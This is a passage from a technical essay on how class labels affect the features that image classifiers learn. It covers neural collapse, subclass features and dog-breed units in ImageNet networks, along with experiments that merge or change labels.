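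Merging labels stops the loss from rewarding distinctions between subclasses only if the network can recognise the merged class without them. That is plausible for a class that merges dog breeds, but less so for one that combines cats and trucks.

### Neural collapse

Another line of theory began with *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training* (Papyan, Han and Donoho, 2020). Papyan and colleagues trained 480 networks on seven image datasets, including ImageNet, and kept training after the networks classified almost every training image correctly. They examined the last-layer activations, the numbers from which a network calculates its class scores. As training went on, the activations for images of the same class converged on the class average, a pattern the researchers named neural collapse.

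Their measure compares the spread within classes to the spread between them. Let $h_{i,c}$ be the activation vector for image $i$ of class $c$, $\mu_c$ the average for that class, and $\mu_G$ the average over all images. Then

$$\Sigma_W = \operatorname*{Ave}_{i,c}\,(h_{i,c}-\mu_c)(h_{i,c}-\mu_c)^\top, \qquad \Sigma_B = \operatorname*{Ave}_{c}\,(\mu_c-\mu_G)(\mu_c-\mu_G)^\top$$

and the within-class variability is

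$$\mathrm{NC}_1 = \frac{1}{C}\,\mathrm{Tr}\big(\Sigma_W \Sigma_B^{\dagger}\big)$$

where Tr is the sum of the diagonal entries and $\dagger$ marks a pseudo-inverse, which works like division for matrices that have no ordinary inverse. With a single activation, these matrices are just variances. Suppose two classes have averages of −50 and +50, so that the between-class variance is 2,500. If the standard deviation within each class is 10, the measure is (100/2,500)/2, or 0.02. If it falls to 0.5, the measure falls to 0.00005. Complete collapse gives zero.

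The class averages also spread out until every pair is equally far apart. The cosine of the angle between any two of them, measured from the overall average, approaches $-1/(C-1)$. For 1,000 classes the cosine is about −0.001, so the angle is almost a right angle. The beagle average ends up as far from the basset hound average as from the fire engine average. Complete collapse would therefore remove all of WordNet's hierarchy from the last layer, even though the network separates broad categories first.

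Neural collapse suggests that the labels alone determine the last layer. Each training image maps to a point that depends only on its label, and the arrangement of the points depends only on the number of classes. If 120 dog breeds are separate classes, each breed gets its own point. Merging them into one class would map every training image of a dog to the same point, so the last layer would no longer distinguish breeds.

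The first mathematical explanations of neural collapse used the unconstrained features model, which treats the last-layer activations of each training image as numbers that training can set freely. The model omits the images themselves, so by assumption its solution can depend only on the labels. *Wide Neural Networks Trained with Weight Decay Provably Exhibit Neural Collapse* (Jacot, Súkeník et al., 2024) calls this the model's major drawback. The paper gives the first proof that gradient descent on a whole deep network makes the spread within classes collapse, for networks that end in at least two linear layers.

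*Neural Collapse is Globally Optimal in Deep Regularized ResNets and Transformers* (Súkeník, Lampert and Mondelli, 2025) partly supports the simpler model. It studies two modern designs in which each block of layers adds a correction to its input. A deep network of this kind can move similar photographs far apart despite the usual training penalty on large weights, because it can spread a large change over many small corrections. To multiply a number by $e^a$, for example, $L$ blocks can each multiply it by about $1 + a/L$. The penalty is the sum of the squared weights, $L \times (a/L)^2 = a^2/L$, which approaches zero as $L$ grows. A deep enough network can therefore move every training image to wherever the loss is lowest with almost no penalty, whatever the image looks like. Súkeník and colleagues proved that the best possible solutions come closer to complete collapse as depth increases.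 They did not prove that training finds those solutions, although their experiments with up to 34 blocks also showed more collapse at greater depth.

Collapse can still preserve some information about individual images. *Neural Collapse under Gradient Flow on Shallow ReLU Networks* (Min, Zhu and Vidal, 2025) analysed a network with one hidden layer, trained on data in which images resemble others in their own class but not those in other classes. Each class collapsed to a line instead of a point, and an image's position on the line depended on its content. That position is a single number, so it would separate two breeds in the same class only if their positions happened to differ.

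Neural collapse describes a network's activations on its training images, but interpretability researchers often show it other images. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran, 2022) found that when a network's activations collapsed on the training images, they did not collapse on test images. Researchers might therefore find breed differences in a network's responses to new photographs even when its responses to the training photographs have almost none.

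### Subclass features that appear and then fade

Xue, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *Which Features are Learnt by Contrastive Learning?*, studied what happens to subclasses under a different loss, the supervised contrastive loss, which trains a network to give images of the same class similar outputs and images of different classes dissimilar ones. This can cause class collapse, where the subclasses can't be recovered from the outputs. Under the strict definition, no linear classifier can predict the subclass of a new image better than chance.

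Xue and colleagues analyze a linear model, $f(x) = Wx + b$. Each image is the sum of a class feature (dog or cat), a subclass feature (fluffy or not), one irrelevant feature (such as a grass or forest background), and noise. If $v_2$ is the direction for fluffiness, the length of $Wv_2$ measures how strongly the model responds to fluffiness.

Every minimum-loss solution gives all training images of a class the same output, but these solutions can behave differently on new images. The data have far more dimensions than there are training images, so the training images do not vary along some directions, and some of these directions overlap with fluffiness. A model can respond along them without changing its output on any training image. Some minimum-loss solutions therefore identify nearly all fluffy animals in new images, but the one with the smallest weights does not respond to fluffiness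 when the feature averages zero over the data, and barely responds to it otherwise.

Gradient descent does learn fluffiness early. Xue and colleagues proved this for cases in which the feature's average over the data is far enough from zero. In their simulations, the model then lost the feature again. They also trained a deep network on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, using only 20 broad labels. The network's ability to distinguish the 100 classes in test images likewise improved for about 200 epochs and then declined. There is no proof that the decline must occur. Xue and colleagues attribute it to a tendency of gradient descent to find simple solutions. If they are right, whether an interpreter finds a subclass feature depends partly on when training stopped.

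### Subclasses that stay separate

Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023), in *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, proved that a network can keep subclasses apart even when the labels do not distinguish them. Their data form four clusters, whose centres are at right angles to one another. The first two clusters have one label and the other two have another. The network has one hidden layer, and training changes only the weights into that layer. Take two images $x_1$ and $x_2$ from the first cluster and an image $x_3$ from the second. After a set number of training steps, the hidden-layer responses $h$ satisfy, with high probability,

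$$\lVert h(x_1) - h(x_2) \rVert \ll \lVert h(x_1) - h(x_3) \rVert$$

All three images have the same label, but the network's response to $x_3$ is much further from the other two.

This happens because each image's effect on a neuron grows with the square of the neuron's current response to it. If a neuron's random starting weights match one cluster slightly better than another, training amplifies the difference. All the images in a cluster share its centre, while the noise varies from image to image and mostly cancels out, so the neurons align more with the cluster centres than with the noise.

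Subclasses can stay separate even when neural collapse is almost complete. In the earlier example, two classes had averages of −50 and +50, and a within-class standard deviation of 0.5 gave a measure of 0.00005. Suppose one class contains two breeds, with centres 1 apart and a standard deviation of 0.1 within each breed. The measure would hardly change, but the breeds would be ten standard deviations apart and easy to separate. Yang and colleagues found this kind of structure in some real networks trained on merged CIFAR-10 classes, but not in the older VGG design. Similar subclasses also partly merged.

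### Why the theories disagree

In all of these theories, merging labels removes the direct incentive to separate subclasses, but the theories differ on what then happens to subclass features. In Hong and colleagues' model, these features never become strong. Xue and colleagues found that the features form and then fade, and in Yang and colleagues' proof the features are present when training stops.

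Much of the disagreement comes from different assumptions about subclasses. Hong and colleagues assume that each class has many subclasses that share a feature, and that this feature is enough to identify the class. Yang and colleagues assume only two subclasses per class, with no shared feature. In Xue and colleagues' model, the feature that fades is fluffiness, which is present in half of all images, including some of cats, whereas a breed feature in Hong and colleagues' model is present only in images of that breed.

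The loss and the length of training matter too. Yang and colleagues used a loss whose gradient stays constant however confident the network becomes. With cross-entropy, the gradient shrinks as the network grows more confident, which stops the breed detectors from growing in Hong and colleagues' model. Yang and colleagues' proof covers only a fixed number of training steps, so it does not rule out the subclasses merging later.

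ImageNet's dog classes match some assumptions of several theoretical models. There are many breeds and they have a lot in common, as Hong and colleagues assume. But breeds also differ in features such as upright ears, which many breeds share with cats. Upright ears are much more frequent than any single breed, so a network might learn this feature early even without breed labels, though it is unclear whether the feature would last.

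None of these theories models real photographs. Hong, Xue, Yang and their colleagues each define features as vectors chosen in advance and prove results for networks with at most one hidden layer. Súkeník and colleagues cover deep networks and make few assumptions about the images, but describe only the best possible solutions and only the last few layers. They leave open whether collapse extends through a fixed fraction of the network's layers, and Hui and colleagues have only preliminary evidence of collapse in earlier layers. Many of the units that interpretability researchers describe, including those for dog snouts, are in hidden layers well before the last. A network trained with one "dog" label could detect ears and coats in those layers, use them to recognise dogs, and discard the differences between breeds only at the end.

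## Counting features in trained networks

Much of the early evidence about the features in real networks came from people inspecting trained ones. In June 2015, three engineers at Google published *Inceptionism* (Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka, 2015), which described a method later called DeepDream and showed pictures full of animals, many of them dogs. The method works like feature visualisation, but it starts from a photograph and has no fixed target. The user chooses a layer, and the program repeatedly changes the photograph to strengthen whatever the layer already responds to. If a cloud looks slightly like a bird, each round makes it look more like one. Early layers produce strokes and simple ornaments, while later layers produce whole objects. One picture of clouds filled with creatures such as an "Admiral Dog" and a "Pig-Snail".

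Mordvintsev and colleagues attribute the animals in DeepDream images to a network trained mostly on images of animals. If it was the standard ImageNet network, "mostly" is a slight exaggeration, since fewer than half of the classes are animals. *Why DeepDream Dreams of Doggies* attributes the dogs to how common they are in the training photographs, a result of the breeds that the ImageNet challenge organisers added in 2012. The essay's examples from networks trained on places and cars show other structures instead of dogs.

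Frequency can't be the whole explanation, though, because ImageNet also has many classes of household objects, and these seldom appear in DeepDream pictures. The essay suggests that they look too different from one another. All birds have eyes and beaks, but a soccer ball, a saxophone and an umbrella have little in common. The photographs can also shape a feature in ways that the labels don't specify. When Mordvintsev and colleagues generated pictures of dumbbells from one network, the dumbbells had muscular arms attached, perhaps because the training photographs always showed someone holding them.

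### Dog units in GoogLeNet

DeepDream's dogs came from GoogLeNet, which many papers call InceptionV1. The appendix to *Feature Visualization* places dog eyes in layer 4a, dogs on leashes in 4c and dog snouts in 4d. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) followed the weights between units to work out how the network recognises a dog's head. Over three layers, one set of units responds to heads facing left and a mirrored set to heads facing right. The two sets inhibit each other, which sharpens the contrast between them. The network then combines them into units that respond to a head facing either way. The network could have used a cruder solution, responding to any jumble of eyes, fur and snout.

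Olah and colleagues find it unsurprising that a network trained to separate about a hundred kinds of dog has many neurons for dogs. The link is plausible, but the dog-head detector is weak evidence for it. A unit that responds to any dog's head doesn't distinguish a beagle from a basset hound. It may help indirectly, by locating the head so that other units can compare the ears, but it would also be useful in a network trained with a single "dog" label.

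Counting units is also an unreliable way to count features, because one unit can respond to several. Layer 4c has a unit that responds to cars, combining windows at the top with wheels at the bottom. The next layer has no car unit and spreads the car feature over several units that mainly respond to dogs, which Olah and colleagues call superposition. This uses fewer units, and later layers can still tell cars from dogs as long as the two don't appear together. Naming each unit after its main response would label these as dog units and leave the car feature out of the count.

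*Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (2019) describes a way to survey a layer without naming its units. The researchers ran a million ImageNet training photographs through GoogLeNet and recorded a layer's activations at one random position in each. They arranged the results on a plane, with similar ones close together, and generated a picture for the average activation in each small area. Their map of layer 4c has regions for animal heads, fur and legs, and one for people. Activations in the people region raise the scores of classes such as "hammer", "flute" and "bow tie", so detecting people is useful to the network even though only three classes name them. The size of a region depends partly on how many of the sampled photographs show its subject, so it is not a fair measure of that subject's importance to the network.

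### One architecture, two datasets

Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014) had already made a more systematic comparison in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*. They examined two networks that shared the design of AlexNet, the convolutional network that won the 2012 ImageNet competition. One had trained on 1.3 million ImageNet photographs in 1,000 object classes. The other had trained on 2.4 million photographs from Places, which were labelled with 205 scene classes, such as "bedroom" and "art gallery", but not with the objects they contained.

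Zhou and colleagues tested whether the scene network relied on objects by taking photographs it classified correctly and repeatedly removing the object that mattered least, until the network got the answer wrong. The bed remained in 87% of the reduced bedroom pictures, the wall in 28% and the window in 21%. A bookcase remained in 96% of the reduced bookstore pictures.

Zhou and colleagues then asked workers on Mechanical Turk to name the units. For each unit, the workers saw the 60 images that activated it most, cropped to the region responsible. They described in their own words what the images had in common, marked any that didn't fit, and classified the theme as a simple element or colour, a texture or material, a surface, an object part, an object or a scene. Zhou and colleagues kept the units for which more than 75% of the images fitted the description, around 60% of the units in each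 layer.

Pool5, the layer examined most closely, has 256 units and is the last layer that still has a grid of positions. In the ImageNet network, 15 of these units detected dogs, and several more detected parts of dogs, such as legs. In the scene network, 15 units detected buildings, nine detected people and six detected lamps, each a particular type. The scene network had more object units overall, even though it was trained without object labels. The ImageNet network had more units for object parts and for simple elements and colours.

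The ImageNet and scene networks differed much less in their early layers. Zhou and colleagues showed both networks a roughly even mixture of ImageNet and scene photographs and picked out the 100 that activated each layer most. In the second pooling layer, 55 of the 100 were ImageNet photographs for the ImageNet network and 47 for the scene network. In the last hidden layer, the corresponding numbers were 78 and 24. Olah and colleagues also found the same curve detectors in networks trained on ImageNet and networks trained on Places, although they describe their evidence as anecdotal. If the training set affects which features form, it seems to do so mainly in the later layers.

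### Frequent objects and useful objects

The 15 dog units may exist because dogs are common in ImageNet's photographs, or because telling dogs apart is a large part of the task. How common an object is and how useful it is for the task go together in ImageNet, but not always in scene photographs. For example, a wall appears in almost every room but is little help in identifying which room it is.

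Zhou and colleagues compared the two explanations using 8,220 photographs of the same 205 kinds of scene, in which people had marked and named the objects. For each object, they counted how often it appeared and how many kinds of scene it identified better than any other object did. The number of units that detected an object had a correlation of 0.54 with how often the object appeared and 0.84 with how many kinds of scene it identified best.

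How often a feature appears depends only on the photographs, but how useful it is also depends on the labels, so comparing the two helps separate the effect of the labels from that of the images. If the same photographs were labeled by country instead of by room, beds would be just as common but much less useful, and the best clue might be the shape of the electrical sockets. If a network's units follow usefulness more closely than frequency, the labels probably helped determine which features formed. The loss calculations in the previous section also predict that labels would have this effect.

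The result is suggestive, but it comes from one network, and Zhou and colleagues did not vary the labels. Frequency and usefulness are also related, since an object that never appears can't be a clue. They don't report how well usefulness predicts the units after controlling for frequency. They matched the workers' descriptions to the object names by hand, and a different matching could change both correlations. The correlations also exclude the scene network's 115 pool5 units that detected no object.

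The comparison between the two networks has a bigger problem, because the photographs changed along with the labels. An ImageNet photograph usually centres on one object, while a scene photograph contains many. The scene network may have lamp units because lamps help to tell rooms apart, or because its photographs contain more lamps. Training on photographs of kitchens and coasts was also unlikely to produce 15 dog units, whatever the labels.

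### What Network Dissection counted

Network Dissection replaced the workers' descriptions with a fixed concept list, which made it practical to compare many networks. Bau and colleagues counted the distinct concepts that units matched in each network's last convolutional layer. Networks trained on Places matched more concepts than networks of the same design trained on ImageNet. They attribute this to scenes containing several objects, which makes more object detectors useful for recognising scenes.

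Zhou, Bau and Torralba (2017), in *Quantifying Interpretations of Deep Visual Representations*, listed the object detectors in AlexNet and in ResNet, a much deeper design:

| Network | Training data | Units that detect an object | Distinct objects | Most frequent detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | ImageNet | 49 | 21 | Dog |
| AlexNet | Places | 81 | 40 | Water |
| ResNet | ImageNet | 858 | 75 | Dog |
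| ResNet | Places | 774 | 84 | Airplane |

In both designs, the network trained on Places has units for more distinct objects than the one trained on ImageNet, but the ResNet trained on ImageNet has more object units in total. The choice of measure matters because Broden, the probe dataset, labels a dog simply as "dog". If a network had ten units for ten breeds, they would count as one distinct object. Places could therefore lead partly because Broden lacks the finer categories that ImageNet labels. One of the two sources of Broden's object labels is a collection of annotated scenes, which may also favour networks trained on scenes.

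The automatic names are not always right either. Bau and colleagues asked people to judge the names of units in an AlexNet trained on Places. In the fifth and last convolutional layer, the judges accepted 71% of the automatic names and 91% of the names written by other people. In the first layer, they accepted 37% of the automatic names and 82% of the human ones. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017), a longer account of the method, reports two object units in the first layer, 127 in the fourth and 114 in the fifth. The automatic names are therefore most reliable in the last layer, which has many object units, and least reliable in the first, which has almost none.

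Zhou, Bau and Torralba also followed individual units while they retrained a network on the other dataset. When they continued training a Places AlexNet on ImageNet, units that had detected other things came to detect dog heads and ears. In the opposite direction, a unit that had detected white dogs came to detect waterfalls. Some units kept their preference for a colour or texture while the object they detected changed. Because the units are the same, the new training must have caused the change, but the photographs and the labels again changed together.

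Bau and colleagues also examined early self-supervised networks, which learn from images without human labels. The networks' tasks included solving jigsaw puzzles made from photographs, colouring greyscale images and predicting the sound that accompanies a video frame. These networks had many texture detectors but few object detectors. Some of the exceptions fit the tasks, such as the sound network's units for people and cars, which both make noise. This is part of the evidence for the hypothesis that units represent the concepts a training task requires. Their example of the colouring network, which had almost no colour detectors, is less convincing because that network received only greyscale images and could hardly have learned to detect colour whatever its task. Some of the networks had also learned from video, so their training images differed as well as their tasks.

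### Groups of classes across layers

The layers of an ImageNet network also reflect groupings broader than its 1,000 classes. *Do Convolutional Neural Networks Learn Class Hierarchy?* (Alsallakh, Jourabloo and colleagues, 2017) tabulated which classes several networks confuse with one another. In more than 98% of the errors, the true and predicted classes were either both natural things or both artefacts. In AlexNet this division was already visible after one pass through the training images.

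Alsallakh and colleagues trained a simple linear classifier on each layer's activations to see what that layer contributes. Classifiers on early layers separated broad groups almost as well as the full network did, but separating individual classes required later layers. The full AlexNet distinguished dogs from other things but often confused the breeds. The training labels contain no hierarchy, so the broad groups must come largely from how the photographs look.

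Alsallakh and colleagues also found divisions within classes. GoogLeNet's responses to photographs labelled "mushroom" fell into several clusters, including one for red mushrooms. Yang and colleagues proved that a network can keep unlabelled subclasses like these separate. For strawberries, the four most relevant units in one middle layer responded to red objects, dotted objects, objects with bumps and roughly triangular natural objects. None of these is specific to strawberries, so the network might well have formed all four without a strawberry class. For some of WordNet's groups, such as "devices", Alsallakh and colleagues found no unit that clearly separated the members from everything else.

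Alsallakh and colleagues then added branches to AlexNet that required its earlier layers to predict broad groups of classes during training. The share of images for which the correct class was missing from the network's five best guesses fell from 19.6% to 13.0%. The photographs were the same, so the extra labels improved accuracy, but the team did not count the features again.

### Are the units really detectors?

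Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) argue in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* that units like these should not be called object detectors. Their main objection is that earlier studies looked only at the images that activate a unit most. One AlexNet unit easily meets the 75% standard that Zhou and colleagues used in 2014, because 59 of its top 60 images show monarch butterflies. But those 59 are only 5% of the 1,241 monarch images that Gale and colleagues tested, and 72 of the 1,241 did not activate the unit at all. If the activation threshold is low enough to include most of the monarchs, more than 99% of the images above it show something else.

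A unit can also get different names depending on the measure used. For one unit in AlexNet's last convolutional layer, people who looked at generated pictures answered "dogs", and the photograph that activated it most showed a flat-coated retriever, but the class with the highest average activation was "monitor". Gale and colleagues also examined the units with the best Network Dissection scores for "bus" in three networks with newer designs. On average, these units responded more strongly to buses than to other things, but none met the 2014 standard.

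The 99% figure is partly due to how rare monarchs are, at 1,241 of 721,536 images. A unit that responded to every monarch and to just 1% of the other images would still have about six false alarms for each hit.

ImageNet's taxonomy causes a further problem, because Gale and colleagues scored AlexNet's units against single classes, and ImageNet has no class "dog". If a unit responded to all 118 dog breeds and to nothing else, the 117 breeds it wasn't scored against would count as false alarms. These would make up about 99% of the images above the threshold, so a perfect dog detector would fail the test. This problem doesn't apply to the bus units, because Gale and colleagues considered all three of ImageNet's bus classes.

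*Curve Detectors* gives another reason to be wary of counting missed images. It examines a GoogLeNet unit that is active only 11% of the time, and then usually weakly. People easily overlook faint curves, so labelling errors could dominate any count of the curves the unit missed. The researchers instead weighted each level of activation by its contribution to the unit's average output. One of them labelled more than 800 images without seeing the activations. With this weighting, curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of the total, a fairly modest majority for a feature much simpler than a dog.

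### Switching units off

If a unit matters to the network, switching it off should lower accuracy on particular classes. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, after other researchers had found that selective units matter no more than others to overall accuracy. In an AlexNet trained on Places, switching off a unit that responds to beds reduced overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but it reduced accuracy on youth hostels by 23 percentage points and on bedrooms by 15. For more than half of the units in the same layer, switching off that unit alone lowered accuracy on at least one class by more than 10 points.

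Gale and colleagues accept that removing selective units harms performance most on the corresponding classes. They think the units respond to some unknown feature that is more common in those classes, rather than detecting the object itself.

In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) studied VGG-16, a network trained to classify 365 kinds of scene. The four units that mattered most for "ski resort" detected snow, mountains, houses and trees. Switching off the 20 units most important for that class reduced the network's accuracy at telling ski resorts from other scenes from 81.4% to 53.5%, where guessing gives 50%. Accuracy across all 365 classes fell only from 53.3% to 52.6%. The researchers chose the units using the training photographs and measured accuracy on other photographs, so the selection method is unlikely to explain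 the drop.

One unit in this network responds to airplanes, although the scene labels include "airfield", "hangar" and "runway" but no label for airplanes themselves. A threshold on the unit's activation separates ImageNet's two airplane classes from the other classes with a balanced accuracy of 85.6%, which is the average of its accuracy on airplanes and its accuracy on everything else. The same unit would do badly on Gale and colleagues' measure. If it is right 85.6% of the time in both groups, it would select about 84 other images from ImageNet-1k for every airplane it selected.

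The two sides therefore disagree more about what to call the units than about how they behave. Gale and colleagues describe the required level of selectivity as a matter of terminology, and suggest that a detector might at least have more hits than misses and more hits than false alarms. A weaker claim is enough to show that labels influence units, because training can produce a unit that favours dogs and helps to classify them even if it misses many. But "15 dog units" should then mean 15 units that respond most strongly to dogs.

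To test whether units for objects such as airplanes and trees depend on training with hundreds of scene labels, Bau and colleagues also examined generative adversarial networks, which learn to produce images that resemble a training set and use no class labels. In a network trained on 2.21 million photographs of kitchens, one layer had 19 units for whole objects and 41 for parts of objects. In another network, trained on photographs of churches, switching off 20 tree units removed 53.3% of the tree pixels from the generated images. Object units can therefore form without class labels. But people had still helped to select the photographs as kitchens or churches, and an oven unit is directly useful for generating realistic ovens.

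## Experiments that change the labels and keep the images

ImageNet and Places differ in both their photographs and their labels, so comparing networks trained on them can't show whether the photographs or the labels produced the dog units. A cleaner experiment is to train the same architecture several times on the same photographs and change only the labels. Researchers have tried coarser, finer and deliberately wrong labels.

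To check what a network learned, some experiments freeze it after training and look in its activations for a distinction that the labels left out. Others train it further on a new task and measure its accuracy there. Further training is a weaker test, because the new task's labels can create features that the original labels did not.

### Five labels for ten classes

Yang and colleagues, who proved that a small network can keep unlabelled subclasses apart, also tested the idea on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They merged the classes in pairs by index number, so that airplanes shared a label with dogs, cars with frogs, birds with horses, cats with ships and deer with trucks. They trained a ResNet-18 on this five-label version, which they call Coarse CIFAR-10, until it classified every training image correctly and its last-layer activations formed five tight clusters,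 as neural collapse predicts.

Each of the five clusters contained two smaller ones. To measure how well these matched the original classes, Yang and colleagues reduced the activations to two dimensions with t-SNE, a method that keeps similar points close together, and used a clustering algorithm to divide each merged class into two groups. They then trained a linear classifier on the activations, using these groups as labels. On test images, it recovered the original ten classes with more than 93% accuracy, about what the same network design reaches when trained on all ten labels. The smaller clusters were still visible after 1,000 epochs.

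The researchers helped the procedure by setting the number of groups to two per label and matching groups to class names in whichever way gave the highest accuracy. The pairs were also easy to separate. A network can hardly recognise "airplane or dog" without detecting airplanes and dogs separately, so training on the five labels still rewarded many of the distinctions among the ten classes.

Dog breeds look much more alike than airplanes and dogs. CIFAR-100 offers a closer comparison because its 100 classes come in 20 official groups of similar things. When Yang and colleagues trained a network on these 20 groups, it mixed crabs with lobsters and bicycles with motorcycles, though it separated bicycles and motorcycles from buses, pickup trucks and trains. When they merged the same 100 classes into 20 random groups, the network separated the classes within each group much better. This separation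 also depended on the network's design and training settings. It appeared in ResNet and DenseNet but not in VGG, and some learning rates and weight penalties made it stronger.

### Merging ImageNet's classes

Huh, Agrawal and Efros (2016), in *What makes ImageNet good for transfer learning?*, had already merged labels on a much larger scale. They kept all 1.2 million photographs of ImageNet-1k and used WordNet's hierarchy to make label sets of 918, 753, 486, 127, 79 and 9 classes. They then trained a separate AlexNet on each set. The set of 127 contains 65 of the original classes and 62 broader ones.

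Huh and colleagues tested whether the network trained on 127 classes could still tell apart the 935 finer original classes missing from its labels. For each photograph from those classes, they found the nearest neighbours in the network's activations and checked whether those neighbours belonged to the same original class as the photograph. Accuracy was only about 15% lower than in a network trained on all 1,000 labels, so most of the information about the finer classes had survived without the labels.

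Part of this may come from how WordNet groups things. If a merged class contains both umbrellas and roofs, a network has to learn features for each, much as it does for "airplane or dog". People had trouble with these WordNet groups in the sorting experiment by Santurkar and colleagues. The 15% is also an average over all the missing classes, and the loss could be larger for dog breeds than for household objects.

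The coarser labels also mattered little for other tasks. After further training on PASCAL, a set of photographs with 20 kinds of object to locate, the network first trained on 127 classes scored 55.5, compared with 58.3 for the one first trained on 1,000 and 41.3 for one that started from random weights. On a scene dataset the scores were 48.7, 52.2 and 35.7 respectively. On both datasets, the 127 classes gave about four fifths of the improvement over random weights that the full 1,000 gave. For scenes and for human actions, the sets of 918 and 753 classes did slightly better than all 1,000. Huh and colleagues tested only AlexNet, and they suggest that a deeper network might make more use of the extra labels.

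Much coarser labels do more damage. *Weakly Supervised Representation Learning with Coarse Labels* (2020) describes a version of ImageNet with 11 classes, one of which combines all 118 dog breeds and another 59 kinds of bird. A network trained only on these labels was worse at separating the original 1,000 classes than one trained without labels, which learned to treat each photograph as its own class. In the label-free network, an image's nearest neighbour had the same original class 42.8% of the time. Adding the 11 labels to the label-free task raised this to 51.4%. The coarse labels added useful information, but a network trained only to predict them lost distinctions that the label-free task preserved.

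ImageNet-1k has many photographs of cars but few labels for them, which makes cars a natural comparison with dogs. According to *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (2018), the ImageNet training set has 12,455 photographs of cars in only ten classes, such as "sports car". If training on these photographs taught a network to distinguish particular models of car, it should help with Stanford Cars, a dataset that labels 196 combinations of make, model and year. The benefit was marginal, both on Stanford Cars and for types of aircraft, where a network called Inception v4 scored 89.0% after ImageNet training and 88.8% without it. However, a network that already scores 88.8% has limited room to improve, and ImageNet training did make it learn faster. The result shows that the car and aircraft labels gave little lasting advantage, but the network could still have contained weak features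 for particular models.

### Do coarse labels teach only shared features?

According to the multi-view theory, a network trained on coarse labels learns mainly what the members of a class have in common. It should therefore recognise a dalmatian as a dog even if all its training dogs were poodles and terriers. Santurkar and colleagues trained networks on broad ImageNet groups, such as "ape" or "fruit", and tested them on subclasses absent from the training data. The networks' accuracy fell by more than 30% in most cases, while the accuracy of people doing a simpler version of the task fell only slightly.

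The networks must have relied partly on features specific to the subclasses in their training photographs. Retraining the last layer on the new subclasses recovered only part of the lost accuracy, so the earlier layers seem to have contributed to the loss. This is hard to explain if the networks learned only features shared across subclasses, although the shared features of some groups may be weak. Here the experimenters changed the photographs and kept the labels, so the result can't show how finer labels would have changed the features the networks learned.

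Huh and colleagues also removed every ImageNet class that matches one of PASCAL's 20 objects, which include dogs, cats and birds, leaving 771 classes. The network's score on PASCAL barely changed, from 58.3 to 57.8. Although this is close to an experiment that removes all the dogs, it is a poor test of dog features because the network trained further on PASCAL's own photographs of dogs before the test, and the score averages over all 20 objects.

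In another experiment, the researchers split the 1,000 classes in two. When they split them at random, similar classes such as dog breeds were likely to fall on both sides, and training on both halves improved accuracy on each. When they put mostly inanimate objects in one part and living things in the other, a network trained on everything did worse on each part than a network trained on that part alone, provided they retrained only the last layer. This suggests that training on similar classes helps, while adding unrelated classes may leave fewer of the network's features for each class. Adding classes also added photographs, though, so the labels may not account for all of the improvement.

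### One class of dogs or a hundred

The most direct experiment on breeds comes from Long, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in Semantic Difference Space*. They randomly picked 100 of the 126 ImageNet classes that they count as dogs. They trained one ResNet-50 on these as 100 separate classes, and another on them as a single class, "dog", alongside 99 randomly chosen non-dog classes. Both networks started from random weights and had 100 classes to predict.

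Long and colleagues then tested whether each network treated the remaining 26 kinds of dog as unfamiliar. They used 15 methods that score how unusual an image is for a network, mostly from the network's outputs or activations. They measured success by AUROC, the probability that a random photograph of an unfamiliar kind gets a higher score than a random photograph of a familiar one. Guessing gives 50%. They repeated the test with 20 non-dog classes.

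| Unfamiliar images | 100 breeds merged into "dog" | 100 breeds as separate classes |
|---|---|---|
| 26 other kinds of dog | 50.0–53.0% | 58.9–76.5% |
| 20 classes of other things | 61.5–81.7% | 93.4–98.0% |

No method did much better than guessing on the new dogs when the labels were merged, but most scored above 70% when the labels were separate. In a t-SNE plot of the activations, the dogs formed one cluster with no clear divisions in the network trained on merged labels. In the network trained on separate labels, the new dogs mostly fell in the gaps between familiar breeds.

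These networks differed in their training images as well as their labels. The merged network trained on photographs from 99 classes that the other network lacked, and if the researchers kept all the dog photographs, only about half of its training set showed dogs. A low unfamiliarity score also doesn't show that the network can't tell breeds apart. A network trained to recognise dogs should give a new breed a low score because it is still a dog, but the network could still respond somewhat differently to beagles and basset hounds.

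Long and colleagues explain the result with a linear classifier. If $\mu_i$ is the average image of class $i$, as a list of numbers, they define the "semantic difference space" as all the directions that can be built from differences between class averages:

$$\mathcal{S} = \mathrm{span}\{\mu_1 - \mu_2, \dots, \mu_{k-1} - \mu_k\}$$

They prove, under simplifying assumptions, that training reduces the classifier's weights outside this space to zero. Changing an image along any other direction then has no effect on the output. Merging the breeds removes the differences between them from the list, so the classifier loses its sensitivity to breed unless some other pair of classes differs in the same way. For example, it might stay sensitive to upright ears because they help to separate dogs from cats. The proof concerns a network's outputs, and a deep network could keep breed information in a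 hidden layer without that information affecting the output.

A second experiment in the same paper avoids the problem of different photographs by training two networks on the same pictures. The pictures come from DomainNet, which shows the same objects in several styles, including photographs, paintings and quick drawings. Long and colleagues trained one network to name 300 kinds of object and the other to name five styles. On new kinds of object, the network trained on objects scored 63.1–75.8% and the one trained on styles scored 49.3–52.4%, so changing only the labels was enough to make new objects look familiar.

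The result was less clear in the reverse test, where the network trained on objects had no style labels but still detected quick drawings as unfamiliar, with scores of 75.1–93.8%. When clip art was the new style, the scores were 37.4–73.7%. Quick drawings differ so much from the other pictures that the shapes and textures useful for naming objects probably differ too. The network therefore keeps some unlabelled distinctions because they overlap with labelled ones.

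Long and colleagues also replaced all 1,000 ImageNet labels with their parent categories and trained a small linear classifier on the frozen features to separate ImageNet photographs from those of other datasets. This classifier can use information that the network's outputs ignore, but it still did worse when the network had been trained on coarse labels, so the loss extended to the features.

### Labels finer than the task needs

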